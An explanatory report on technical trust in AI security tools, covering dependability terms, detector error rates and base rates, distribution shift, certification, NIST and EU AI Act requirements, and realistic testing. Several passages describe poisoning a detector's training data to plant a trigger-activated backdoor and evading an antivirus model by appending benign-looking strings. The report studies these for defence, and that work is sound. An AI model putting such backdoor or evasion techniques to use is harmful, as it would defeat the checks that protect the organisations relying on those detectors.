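# Technical trust in AI cybersecurity systems: reliability, availability and safe failure

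## What it means to trust an AI security system

An AI security system is software that uses a learned model to detect, sort or respond to threats against computers and networks. A learned model is trained on examples, such as millions of files that analysts have labelled harmless or malicious, whereas older security software follows rules that people wrote by hand. Technical trust in such a system means relying on it because of evidence about how it performs and how it fails. Much of the vocabulary comes from dependable computing, a branch of engineering that began settling its terms in 1980. That field was first concerned with broken parts and honest mistakes, but a security system also faces opponents who study it and want it to fail.

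### Three systems and their jobs

Most of these systems support a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. *The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) divides that team's work into five stages: collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating the ones that matter, and responding.

A detector works at the second stage. When someone in accounts is expecting an invoice by email, for example, a model scores the attachment before the message reaches the inbox, and the mail server holds the message back if the score is above a threshold. A triage agent starts from an alert, such as an account signing in from Lisbon and then from Singapore forty minutes later. The agent, which runs on a language model, queries the sign-in logs and checks whether the company's own remote-access network has an exit in Singapore.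 It then either closes the alert or escalates it to an analyst with a summary. An automated responder acts on the verdict. If a laptop begins encrypting files on a shared drive at three in the morning, when nobody is awake to approve a response, the responder cuts the laptop off the network and blocks the account in use on it.

Mistakes by the detector, the triage agent and the responder have different consequences. If the detector misses a malicious attachment, other defences may still catch what the file does once it runs. If the triage agent wrongly closes an alert, the case leaves the queue that a person would have read. If the responder wrongly blocks an account on payroll day, it causes an outage itself, just as an attacker could.

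Detection is the most common use of AI in cybersecurity. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 77% of organisations had adopted AI for cybersecurity, mainly for phishing detection (52%), intrusion and anomaly response (46%) and user-behaviour analysis (40%). In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) surveyed 444 practitioners for the training organisation SANS and found that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow.

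Triage agents are newer, and the figures for them are softer. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, reports from a vendor's survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners that 40% run AI in their SOC and another 56% are evaluating or piloting it. That 40% sits close to Crowley's 36%, and the two questions may be picking up much the same thing, though neither isolates agents. The Hacker News (2026), summarising the SOC-CMM survey of security operations centres, gives 118% growth in a year for AI agents, a rate that could start from almost nothing. The usual reason for buying one is volume. According to Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, enterprises face upwards of 3,000 alerts a day and in many organisations nearly half go uninvestigated. (Kohgadai's median organisation takes in about 100 a day, so the flood is mostly a large-company problem.)

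There is even less evidence about responders. *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale*, from the software vendor Splunk, reports that 84% of organisations call their approach AI-assisted or AI-augmented rather than fully autonomous. An organisation could automate one step, such as isolating a laptop, and still describe its approach that way, so the figure doesn't set an upper limit on the number of responders in use.

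### Running, right and safe

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard definitions. A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. Availability is "readiness for correct service", reliability is "continuity of correct service", and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. Service is correct when it does what the system is for, so a detector can meet its specification and still fail if the specification omitted a threat such as malicious phone apps.

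Operators need to define these ideas in measurable terms. For an AI security system, availability usually means the share of time or requests for which the system gives a usable answer soon enough. Reliability means that it keeps performing the required task correctly, over time and across stated conditions. A monitoring page that only checks whether the server responds can miss failures of both.

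An AI security system can respond on time and still be wrong. For example, a malware detector might answer every request within a few milliseconds but give a low score to each copy of a new malware family. Avižienis and colleagues call this a content failure. A system can also fail while its model remains as accurate as on the day of purchase. In a halt failure, the program around the model crashes, as happened in November 2025 when a bad data file took down Cloudflare's bot-scoring software and many websites with it. In a timing failure, the answers arrive too late, such as after the mail server has stopped waiting. Testing the model's accuracy will not detect halt or timing failures.

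The third case is worse than the other two because the system is wrong and nobody notices. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signaled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignaled ones. A crash is usually signaled. But when a triage agent mistakes a real intrusion for a holiday trip and closes the alert, it produces a tidy explanation in the same format as its correct ones. Crowley identifies the danger in current practice as the risk that a system will perform badly and "no one will know when it does."

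The cause of a silent failure can also be present long before the failure occurs. In the dependability vocabulary, a *fault* (the cause) produces an *error* (a wrong internal state), which may in turn produce a *failure* (wrong external behavior). A fault is dormant until it produces an error. For example, an attacker might slip doctored files into a detector's training data so that the model passes any file containing a certain string of bytes. That fault stays dormant through every acceptance test and produces an error only when a file with that string arrives.

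Designers aim instead for graceful failure, which someone notices, which does limited harm, and which leads to a planned, reduced level of service. In the terms of the 2004 taxonomy, the failure is signaled and minor, and it leaves the system in a degraded mode, such as slow, limited or emergency service. A minor failure does about as much harm as correct service does good, while a catastrophic failure does orders of magnitude more harm. If a triage agent designed to fail gracefully loses its connection to its language model, it reports the loss and sends all alerts to the analysts, most severe first. The warning mechanism also needs testing, because it can raise false alarms or miss real failures.

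These properties can conflict, and Avižienis and colleagues list availability and safety as one such pair. For example, a responder that isolates machines at the slightest suspicion limits the spread of an intrusion but disrupts the staff's work.

### Counting a detector's errors

Reliability needs numbers. Take an invented day on which a detector scores 10,000 files, 100 of them malicious.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
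|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

A detector might scan 10,000 files in a day, 100 of them malicious, and flag 90 of the malicious files and 99 of the benign ones. Its detection rate (also called recall) is the share of malicious files that it flags, which is 90%. Its false-positive rate is the share of benign files that it wrongly flags, which is 1%. Its precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, which is 90 out of 189, or about 48%. Just over half of the flagged files are therefore harmless, despite the low false-positive rate. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all files that are malicious (here 1%), and falls as attacks get rarer.

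Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is close to useless here. This detector scores 98.9%, while a program that marked every file as safe would score 99%.

Misses are also harder to discover than false alarms. People review the 99 false alarms and can count them. The 10 misses look the same to the team as the 9,801 files that the detector correctly passed, so the team will learn of them only if another defence catches them or someone notices the damage. The detection rate, the measure buyers most want, is therefore by far the hardest of the three to know in live use.

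### Distribution shift, and why it never ends

Every figure in that table applies only to one mix of files on one day. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained on. If *x* is the measured features of an item and *y* is whether it is malicious or benign, the training data is a sample from a joint distribution P(*x*, *y*). Each kind of shift changes a different part of that distribution.

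In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), changes while P(*y*|*x*), the probability that an item with given features is malicious, stays the same. For example, when a company adopts a new programming language, its developers may start producing thousands of legitimate programs with an internal layout that was rare in the training data. The model then has little basis for judging them.

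The base rate can also change, which means that P(*y*) shifts while P(*x*|*y*), what malicious and benign items look like, stays the same. For example, a phishing campaign against a hospital might raise malicious mail from one message in a thousand to one in twenty. The detection rate and false-positive rate should stay the same, and precision should rise. Precision should fall when developers train a model on a collection that is half malware and a customer then runs it on an office network where malware is rare.

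Concept drift, a change in what counts as malicious (formally, in P(*y*|*x*)), harms the evidence more than any other kind of change. For example, a remote-support tool is ordinary software while the IT department uses it. If criminals adopt the tool and the department drops it, a copy on a laptop now indicates an intruder, even though the file is identical. The old test set still labels the file harmless, so a model can score perfectly on that test set and fail in use.

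Retraining fixes occasional shifts in the data in many applications of machine learning, but *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) explains why this does not work in security. Attackers can keep probing a defence until something gets through, and they can rehearse on someone else's model, because an input that fools one model often fools others trained for the same task. They also supply part of the training data, since examples of malicious behaviour come from them. A patient intruder can get an intrusion detector to classify his activity as normal, and an attacker may need to tamper with only 1% of the training samples to plant a backdoor. The attackers' tools and the networks themselves also keep changing, so data on what is normal soon goes out of date.

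Hoffman cites a case in which researchers reverse-engineered a commercial antivirus engine and found that its model strongly associated certain sequences of characters with harmless files. When they added such a sequence to malware, the engine classified the malware as harmless. The obvious fix is to train the model on malware altered in this way, but that often makes it worse at detecting ordinary malware. Hoffman calls this the accuracy-robustness tradeoff.

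His picture leaves some room for hope. Disguised malware still has to work, and many attacks that succeed in a laboratory break the malware or run into a different defence. Vendors therefore tend to worry less than academics, at least while a model is one layer among several. They have less reason for confidence as organisations give the model more to do alone.

### The argument against trust

*Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi, 2019) uses facts like these to argue that trust in AI for cybersecurity is unwarranted, and that the standards bodies then working on "trustworthy AI" were pursuing the wrong goal.

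The argument depends on defining trust as delegating a task with little or no control over how the other party performs it. Reliance also involves delegation, but the delegator keeps some control, including the power to stop the work. Trust is justified only if the delegator can assess trustworthiness, which consists of the probability that the trustee will do as expected, predicted from its past behaviour, and a measure of the risk if it does not. Trust is a mistake when that probability is too low or nobody can estimate it.

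They then argue that nobody can estimate it for AI in security. The models' inner workings are opaque, and there are far too many possible disturbances of the input to test them all. Above all, a good track record does not predict how the system will stand up to an attack that nobody has tried yet, and it cannot show that the system is clean today, since a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears. They conclude that defenders should keep delegating work to AI, but under three kinds of control.

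The first requirement is in-house development. Suppliers of systems for critical national infrastructure should build the models and collect, check and store the training data themselves. The second is adversarial training, in which developers pit the system against an AI system that attacks it, to a standard of refinement that the certifier sets. The third is constant monitoring against a clone. The provider keeps a second copy of the system in controlled conditions, runs regular simulated attacks on it to establish its baseline behaviour, and raises an alert when the deployed copy diverges from that baseline by more than a threshold. One suggestion is that the threshold could be zero for a system that meets the first two requirements.

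Taddeo and colleagues admit that these requirements may cost too much for ordinary commercial products, and the 2026 figures support this for the first requirement. The most common approach among Crowley's respondents, at 38%, is to run vendors' AI products without any customisation. Adversarial training involves the tradeoff already described, and Hoffman adds that synthetic attacks can harden a model against different attacks from the ones it will face. If the backdoor was in the model before it was cloned, both copies have it, and comparing them can't reveal it until the trigger appears. Cloning is therefore good at catching tampering after deployment, but protection against earlier tampering depends on the first requirement, which most buyers cannot meet.

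### The case for certification

Engineers in other fields certify systems and then trust them, and dependability researchers see no contradiction in this. Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted", and trust as "accepted dependence". Dependence in this sense comes in degrees and can be excessive. Numbers can justify it. In a standard example from lecture slides in the University of Pisa's *Dependability foundations*, avionics designers worked to a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹. By this argument, if statistics can warrant trust in a flight computer, a certificate that names the threats, the environment and the acceptable failure rate can warrant trust in a detector.

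Certificates also help organisations that lack the expertise to test a security system themselves. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 54% of organisations named a lack of knowledge or skills as an obstacle to using AI for security. A small firm cannot run adversarial exercises against its antivirus product, but it can read a certificate from someone who has.

Some properties can also be proved. Hoffman describes the "monotonic" classifier, which learns only signs of malice, not signs of innocence. Adding harmless-looking material to a malicious file can therefore never lower the file's score, which rules out the trick that beat the antivirus engine above. Microsoft was running three such models in its antivirus service by 2021. They are less accurate overall and can still be evaded in other ways, but the guarantee does not depend on what attackers have tried so far.

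Part of this disagreement is about the word "trust", which Taddeo and colleagues define as going without supervision and Avižienis and colleagues do not. Taddeo and colleagues also want standards, so long as these serve reliability and require monitoring. The real disagreement is over whether a test passed last year is evidence of how a system will perform against an adversary next year. The avionics figure is weak support here, because faults such as metal fatigue do not adapt to tests as an adversary can. Avižienis and colleagues note that engineers usually model the probability of failure for non-malicious faults. The sceptics have the stronger case on broad claims ("detects 99% of malware"). A certificate for a narrow property such as monotonicity can hold up for as long as the vendor's updates preserve that property.

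From here on, technical trust therefore means relying on a system in proportion to the evidence while continuing to supervise it. Supervision means that someone checks a sample of the system's verdicts, that failures trigger an alert, and that somebody has the authority and the means to switch the system off. A person need not read every verdict, which would defeat the purpose of the software. Avižienis and colleagues suggest judging how much an organisation already trusts a component by how little it has prepared for that component's failure, whatever its policy says. By that test, a company trusts its responder a great deal if the responder can block any account at night and nobody on call knows how to unblock one.

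## Stating what the system must do before testing it

A test is informative only if the system could fail it. No product can fail the requirement "The product shall detect advanced threats with high accuracy and minimal disruption", because after any trial the vendor can call the accuracy high and the disruption minimal. A testable requirement specifies the decision the system makes and its operating scope. It also rates the harm from a miss and from a false alarm, sets a deadline for each answer and a target for availability, and states what the system must do with anything outside its scope.

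### Scope, costs and deadlines

A statement of requirements starts with the decision the system must make, such as whether to hold or deliver a message, because that determines what counts as an error. An instruction to "assess the risk of this message" doesn't specify a decision. Writing down the decision also forces the buyer to define "malicious". An anti-phishing team would classify a PDF that links to a fake login page as malicious, but an anti-malware team would classify it as harmless if it contained no harmful code. If the vendor and the buyer disagree about such files, they will get different detection rates from the same test.

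The operating scope is the written list of inputs, environments and loads to which a performance claim applies. For an attachment detector, it might list the file types, the largest file size, the mailboxes and the number of messages per second. The security team can use it to see when earlier evidence no longer applies, for instance when the company starts accepting a new file format. However, a vendor can raise almost any detection rate by narrowing the scope, and detecting 99% of malicious ordinary files is of little use if the scope excludes the password-protected archives that attackers send. Buyers should therefore measure how much of their own traffic falls within the scope.

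Losses from errors can be measured in money or in hours. The loss from a false alarm is usually easy to estimate. It includes some minutes of an analyst's time and the harm from a late message or a blocked account. The loss from a miss varies widely from case to case, so the estimate is an average, and it should allow for the other defences that may still stop the attack.

The requirements should state what share of answers must meet the deadline. A detector that responds in 400 milliseconds on average may still take thirty seconds over one file in a hundred, by which time the mail server has timed out. The availability target should count those late answers as missing.

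Buyers tend not to specify what the system must do with inputs outside its scope. If a detector returns a score of zero for a file it could not open, the mail server will deliver that file as safe. Buyers should require a separate result, such as "not judged", and specify where the file goes next.

### What rare attacks do to precision

Suppose a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate watches 1,000,000 events a day, such as sign-ins and network connections, and 100 of them are malicious. It flags 99 of the malicious events, but it also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 benign ones, or about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,099 alerts are real, so the precision is about 9% despite the low false-positive rate. At five minutes an alert, the team would spend about 92 hours a day reading them.

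Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then

precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

To find the false-positive rate that gives a chosen precision *p*, solve for *f*:

*f* = *d* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

For a precision of 50%, the last fraction equals 1, so the highest allowable false-positive rate is 0.99 × 0.0001 / 0.9999, or about 0.0099%. The detector can wrongly flag at most about one benign event in 10,000, a tenth of the brochure figure. Confirming that it meets this limit takes at least tens of thousands of benign test events. As a rule of thumb, half of the alerts are real when the false-positive rate is about equal to the base rate.

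| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

A better detection rate hardly helps. If the detector caught all 100 attacks, its precision would rise from 9.0% to 9.1%.

Axelsson (1999) brought this argument to the field in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging an alarm by the quality of the test while forgetting how rare the thing tested for is. Axelsson concluded that, on reasonable assumptions and contrary to earlier belief, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system. His later journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the false alarm rate a useful system needs may in some cases be unattainably low.

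The arithmetic is sound, but its inputs are open to dispute, including the choice of what to count. Suppose those million events come from 5,000 employees, and the detector scores each employee's whole day instead of each event. If an intruder controls 10 of the accounts, the base rate is 0.2%, twenty times higher than before. With the same two error rates, the detector would raise about 10 true alarms and 5 false ones. But a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is much harder to achieve for a whole day than for a single event. Each employee produces 200 events a day, so if false alarms fell independently, a system that flagged anyone with at least one flagged event would flag about 18% of innocent employees.

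Another way to reduce the number of false alarms is to study them. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) returns to Axelsson's argument and calls for analyzing false positives as deeply as true positives. This could quickly reduce false alarms where a few causes, such as a nightly backup job, produce most of them.

The base rate is the input that buyers know least about, since they can count only the attacks that somebody found. It is therefore sensible to calculate precision over a range of base rates. With 10 attacks a day instead of 100, the precision of the detector above falls to 1%, and with 1,000 it rises to 50%, though the product is the same in each case. Because precision depends on how often attackers strike, a contract should instead fix the detection rate and the false-positive rate, which the vendor can influence. The buyer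 can use the precision estimates to plan staffing.

### Advising, closing and acting

Error rates that are acceptable for one use can be dangerous for another. When a system only advises, a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes, so a precision of 9% may be tolerable if there are few enough alerts for the team to read. An advisory detector therefore needs a cap on alerts per day, which the buyer should set according to the staff available. If the cap is only a percentage, the workload will grow with the traffic.

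The requirement for a system that closes alerts should limit the share of *real* alerts it closes. Suppose a triage agent receives the 1,099 alerts from the example, closes 95% of the false ones and wrongly closes 2% of the real ones. Analysts now see only about 147 alerts, of which 97 are real, but they miss two attacks in addition to those the detector missed. The share of closures that are correct is a poor substitute for this requirement, because most alerts are false to begin with. The vendor could truthfully report 99.8% for this agent, but an agent that closed every alert unread would still score 91%.

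For a system that acts, the harm from a false alarm depends on what it acts on. Let *F* be the cost of acting wrongly, and let *D* be the damage that the system prevents by acting at once, compared with waiting for a person. Acting at once pays when the probability *p* that the alert is real satisfies

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*).

*D* is less than the full cost of an intrusion, because without the automatic response an analyst would still have stepped in, perhaps 15 minutes later. Suppose that delay would cost $5,000. If wrongly cutting off a laptop costs $100, the responder should act whenever the chance of a real attack is above 2%. If wrongly cutting off the payment server costs $20,000, it should act only above 80%. The same detector could therefore isolate laptops automatically but only recommend isolating servers. The *p* in the formula is the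 probability that an individual alert is a real attack. The day's average precision is a poor substitute because it mixes near-certain alerts with doubtful ones.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (*INFORMS Journal on Computing*, 2008) describes two bad extremes: acting on every signal, which is expensive because so many are false, and ignoring the signals, which makes the system useless. It proposes "waiting-time" policies as a middle course, in which the defender waits for a time before responding. One reason to wait is that more evidence may come in. In the example, an alert raises the odds of an attack by a factor of 990 (99% divided by 0.1%), from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10. A second alert from an independent detector of the same quality would raise them to about 98 to 1. Independence is hard to achieve, however, because two detectors that both look at sign-in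 locations will both raise false alerts about the same business trip.

### A filled-in specification

The table below is for an imaginary insurer that wants a detector for email attachments. All its figures are invented.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Decision | Hold an incoming message for review, or deliver it |
| Meaning of "malicious" | The attachment runs harmful code or leads to a page that steals passwords; two analysts must agree |
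| Operating scope | Office documents, PDFs and unencrypted zip archives up to 50 MB, from outside senders to staff mailboxes, at up to 20 attachments a second |
| Expected traffic | 200,000 attachments a day, about 40 of them malicious (plausible range 10 to 400) |
| Cost of a miss | $500 on average, after allowing for other defences |
| Cost of a false alarm | $10, for four minutes of review and a late message |
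| Detection rate | At least 95% |
| False-positive rate | At most 0.015%, at the same threshold as the detection rate |
| Time allowed | Two seconds for 99% of attachments; an answer after ten seconds counts as no answer |
| Availability | A usable answer for 99.9% of attachments in scope, each month |
| Outside the scope | Return "not judged" with the reason; the mail server sends the file to a sandbox, a sealed machine that opens it and records what it does |
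| On failure | Raise an alarm within one minute and hand over to the older rule-based scanner |
| Withdrawal | The engineer on call switches the detector to advice only after 100 false alarms in a day, or if a monthly check puts detection below 90% |

The rows must be consistent with one another. On a normal day, the detector would hold 38 malicious messages and 30 harmless ones for review, a precision of 56%. Reviewing them would take four and a half hours, which is what the insurer's one available analyst can manage. The false-positive limit is based on that capacity.

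The costs alone would allow a looser setting. With the $500 cost of a miss as *D* in the reasoning above, it pays to hold any message with more than a 2% chance of being malicious. If a trial shows that the product can't reach 95% detection within 30 false alarms a day, the insurer must pay for more reviewing or accept more misses, and it can use the two cost rows to choose.

A phishing campaign that raised the daily number of malicious attachments to 400 would push precision to 93%, the team's highest ever, but would also create 27 hours of reviewing. This is also why the insurer based the withdrawal row on false alarms. If it had written "100 held messages" instead, a real campaign would have caused the detector to be switched off.

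### What NIST asks for

Official documents support most of these rows but rarely give numbers for them. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, is voluntary and is not specific to any sector or use.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that bears on specifications, lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve. The organisation should document the system's intended scope, the limits of its knowledge and the potential costs of its errors. It should demonstrate performance in conditions similar to those of deployment, and show that the system can fail safely, "particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". It should also assign responsibility for switching off a system that performs badly. It should record the risks that it cannot or will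 not measure, which for a detector would surely include the attacks nobody noticed, and consider viable non-AI alternatives.

Version 1.0 is still current, but NIST is revising it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, which would not affect the outcomes above. NIST may also add a more relevant version for operators of critical infrastructure. It released a concept note for that version in April 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

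NIST's second document is closer to the subject. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, go through the outcomes of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and add considerations for AI, with a separate column for defenders who use it. Several of these translate directly into requirements:

- confidence thresholds that indicate whether an output is reliable enough to act on, together with human checks
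- human approval, or a policy-based check, before the AI changes the network
- automatic failover to a trusted version of the model
- computing capacity reserved for defence during incidents
- defined triggers for rolling back an AI component

The draft ranks failover as a high priority for defenders and approval of network changes as a moderate one. Megas and colleagues call this ranking subjective and expect it to vary with each organisation's tolerance for risk. An organisation whose responder can block any account, for example, might well reverse the order.

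The Profile is still a preliminary draft. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned a fuller public draft for later that year, but in autumn 2026 the project page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". The page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, with "SI" standing for "super intelligence", probably because of an executive order of 29 September 2026. *NASA replaces AI with superintelligence under Trump order* (UA.News, 2026) reports that NASA is changing its vocabulary because of that order, which leaves the federal definition of artificial intelligence unchanged. The new name therefore does not remove ordinary malware detectors from the Profile's scope.

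### ISO/IEC standards and the EU AI Act

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover this subject in several documents. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. A NIST crosswalk matches the NIST framework's outcomes to clauses in the standard's final draft on risk assessment, risk treatment and the documentation of data, tools and staff. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence of how a vendor manages its work, but a well-managed vendor can still sell a detector that raises too many false alarms. ISO/IEC 25059 applies more directly to the product, because its quality model names the characteristics to specify and evaluate in an AI system. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. These standards can help a buyer decide what to measure, but the acceptable value depends on the use.

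Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve this with redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require any particular fallback.

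The appliedAI Institute's guide, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, points out that the Act also does not clearly define any of these three terms. The detector with 1,000 false alarms a day has an accuracy of 99.9%, and a provider could honestly declare that figure even though ten of every eleven alerts were false. The Act requires providers to declare the "relevant" metrics, which should rule this out, but there is still room to argue about which metrics are relevant.

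Most AI security systems probably fall outside Article 15. The Act treats AI systems as high-risk when they serve as safety components of critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply, but under Recital 55 of the text adopted in 2024, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A behaviour-monitoring tool that a company also used to evaluate employees would not be solely for cybersecurity, and it could become high-risk under the Act's separate heading on employment.

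"EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for systems that qualify as high-risk. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as critical infrastructure and employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

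### What the buyer must decide

Neither NIST nor the Act sets limits on missed attacks or false alarms, or specifies which accounts a responder may block without asking. NIST rightly leaves these decisions to each organisation, based on its own risk tolerance, because a hospital and a games studio should not make the same choices. But many buyers lack the expertise to make them.

Much of the work needs no expertise in machine learning. A buyer can count its events, guess at a range of base rates and calculate the daily false alarms with simple arithmetic. It can also ask the vendor for the detection rate and the false-positive rate at the same threshold and on the same test. Lowering the threshold detects more attacks but also produces more false alarms, so a vendor that quotes each rate at its best setting is describing performance that the product cannot achieve at any single setting.

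## Testing a detector under realistic conditions

A vendor can quote both error rates from the same test, at the same threshold, and still mislead the buyer if the test was easier than the job. Tests of learned detectors tend to be easy because developers usually shuffle one collection of labelled items, train the model on most of them and test it on the rest. The test items therefore come from the same months, networks and attackers as the training items. Sommer and Paxson (2010) criticised this kind of testing in *Outside the Closed World*, where they asked why so few of the learned intrusion detectors in research papers had reached working networks. Part of their answer was that learned models are much better at recognising things similar to what they have already seen than at finding something new, and a shuffled test contains almost nothing new.

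Flawed testing persisted in security research despite an earlier warning. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences and found that every paper contained at least three of ten common errors. In 73% of the papers, they found at least some data snooping, which means training a model with information that would not be available in practice. All 49 of the papers' authors who answered a survey agreed that their own work might contain at least one of the ten errors.

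A realistic test takes away the model's unfair advantages one at a time:

1. Train on older data and test on newer data.
2. Keep malicious items as rare in the test as they are in use.
3. Remove whole attack families from the training data and test on those.
4. Test on data from another network.
5. Have someone try to evade the detector.

The first two steps need only dates and a count, while the last needs skilled attackers. If a detector fails early, the buyer avoids paying for the remaining steps.

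### Splitting the data by time

Malware comes in families, which are groups of programs that share much of their code. Suppose a family first appears in June. If a developer shuffles a year's files before dividing them, some June files land in the training set, and the model easily recognises their relatives in the test set. No detector running in May could have had that help. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, called this error temporal bias. Their remedy is to make every training item older than every test item. The harmless and malicious items must also come from the same period, or the model may learn to tell old files from new ones. (If all the malicious apps predate a certain Android function, any app that calls the function will look harmless.)

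The effect is large. In an extended version of that study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested Drebin, a well-known Android malware detector, on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about a tenth of them malicious. They measured F1, which combines precision and the detection rate into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Drebin, an Android malware detector, had an F1 of 0.85 with shuffled data. Its F1 fell to 0.47 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following four years. The F1 of a neural network that used the same features fell further, from 0.84 to 0.36.

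Nobody should run a detector for four years without an update, so 0.47 is too pessimistic a forecast for a maintained product. The *TESSERACT* method therefore also divides the test period into slots, such as months, to show how fast performance decays. A buyer should look at the results for the number of months that usually pass between the vendor's updates. In another respect the test was too easy, because it excluded doubtful apps that a detector in use has to score. Kan and colleagues left out apps that only one to three antivirus engines had flagged, about 9% of the source collection, because including them could disadvantage detectors designed around a different cut-off. Arp and colleagues, a group that includes four of the same researchers, say that testers must not remove items with uncertain labels from the test data.

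A buyer cannot retrain a vendor's model but can keep the version released in March, switch off updates, and test that version on files that first appeared in April and May. The buyer should wait a while before labelling those files, because antivirus verdicts on new malware keep changing.

### Keeping attacks rare

The second step keeps the test from overstating the detector's precision. The detector from the first section had a precision of 48% when 1% of the files were malicious, which gives an F1 of 0.62. On a test set that is half malware, the same detector would have a precision of 98.9% and an F1 of 0.94.

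The right share of malware in a test set depends on where the detector will run. Kan and colleagues collected estimates of malware's share of Android apps, mostly between 6% and 10%, but they note that in some measurements most program downloads are malware. Only the test set has to match the real share, so developers may add extra malware to the training set, which makes a model catch more malware but also raise more false alarms.

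If only one event in 10,000 is an attack, a realistic test set must be very large to contain enough attacks. The tester can instead measure the detection rate on a collection of attacks and the false-positive rate on a large sample of ordinary traffic, then calculate precision with the formula from the previous section.

A detector can learn to recognise where items came from instead of which ones are attacks, because attacks and ordinary items often come from different places. Arp and colleagues trained Drebin on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's official store and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app markets, and it detected 96% of the malware. When they took the malicious apps from Google's store as well, it detected 85%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the model had partly learned where an app came from. Accuracy fell only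 from 99.4% to 98.0%, so anyone checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

### Good ranking with almost no detection

A test must also evaluate the detector's threshold, which the developers must fix before they see the test data. Arp and colleagues warn against tuning it on the test set, since an operator has no labelled future traffic to tune it on.

Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* that a fixed threshold can fail badly. They used five days of public traffic data that a Canadian institute generated in a controlled network. Each record describes one flow, an exchange between two machines, using figures such as the number, size and timing of its packets. In a shuffled test, their model detected 99.8% of the attack flows. They then trained it on Monday to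 Thursday, froze it, and replayed Friday's 703,000 flows in order. With the threshold at 0.5, the model detected 8% of the attack flows.

The model's ranking of the flows held up much better. The usual measure of ranking is AUC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless flow, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Friday the AUC was 0.84 for a model that used conventional flow figures and 0.86 for one that also used entropy features, which describe how varied a flow's packets are.

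Detection can collapse while AUC stays high because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose attacks scored around 0.9 during training and harmless flows around 0.05. On Friday, unfamiliar attacks score around 0.3 and harmless flows still score around 0.05. Every attack still ranks above every harmless flow, so AUC is a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.5 detects none of the attacks. Bouke and colleagues also tried a threshold calculated from the training scores. For the combined model, that threshold was 0.705, and detection was still 8%.

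Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks, but an AUC of 0.85 is less impressive than it seems because AUC averages over all thresholds, including those that would flag half of the harmless traffic. If the scores of attacks and harmless flows followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.85 would detect about 5% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Arp and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the area only up to the highest false-positive rate that operators could tolerate.

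The Friday result needs some caution. The model was one day out of date, and the change was mainly in the attacks, which were traffic floods and port scans (probes for open services) of kinds that the earlier days barely covered. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, detected 28% of attacks in a similar test. The study's breakdowns are also inconsistent about whether the model mostly missed the floods or the scans.

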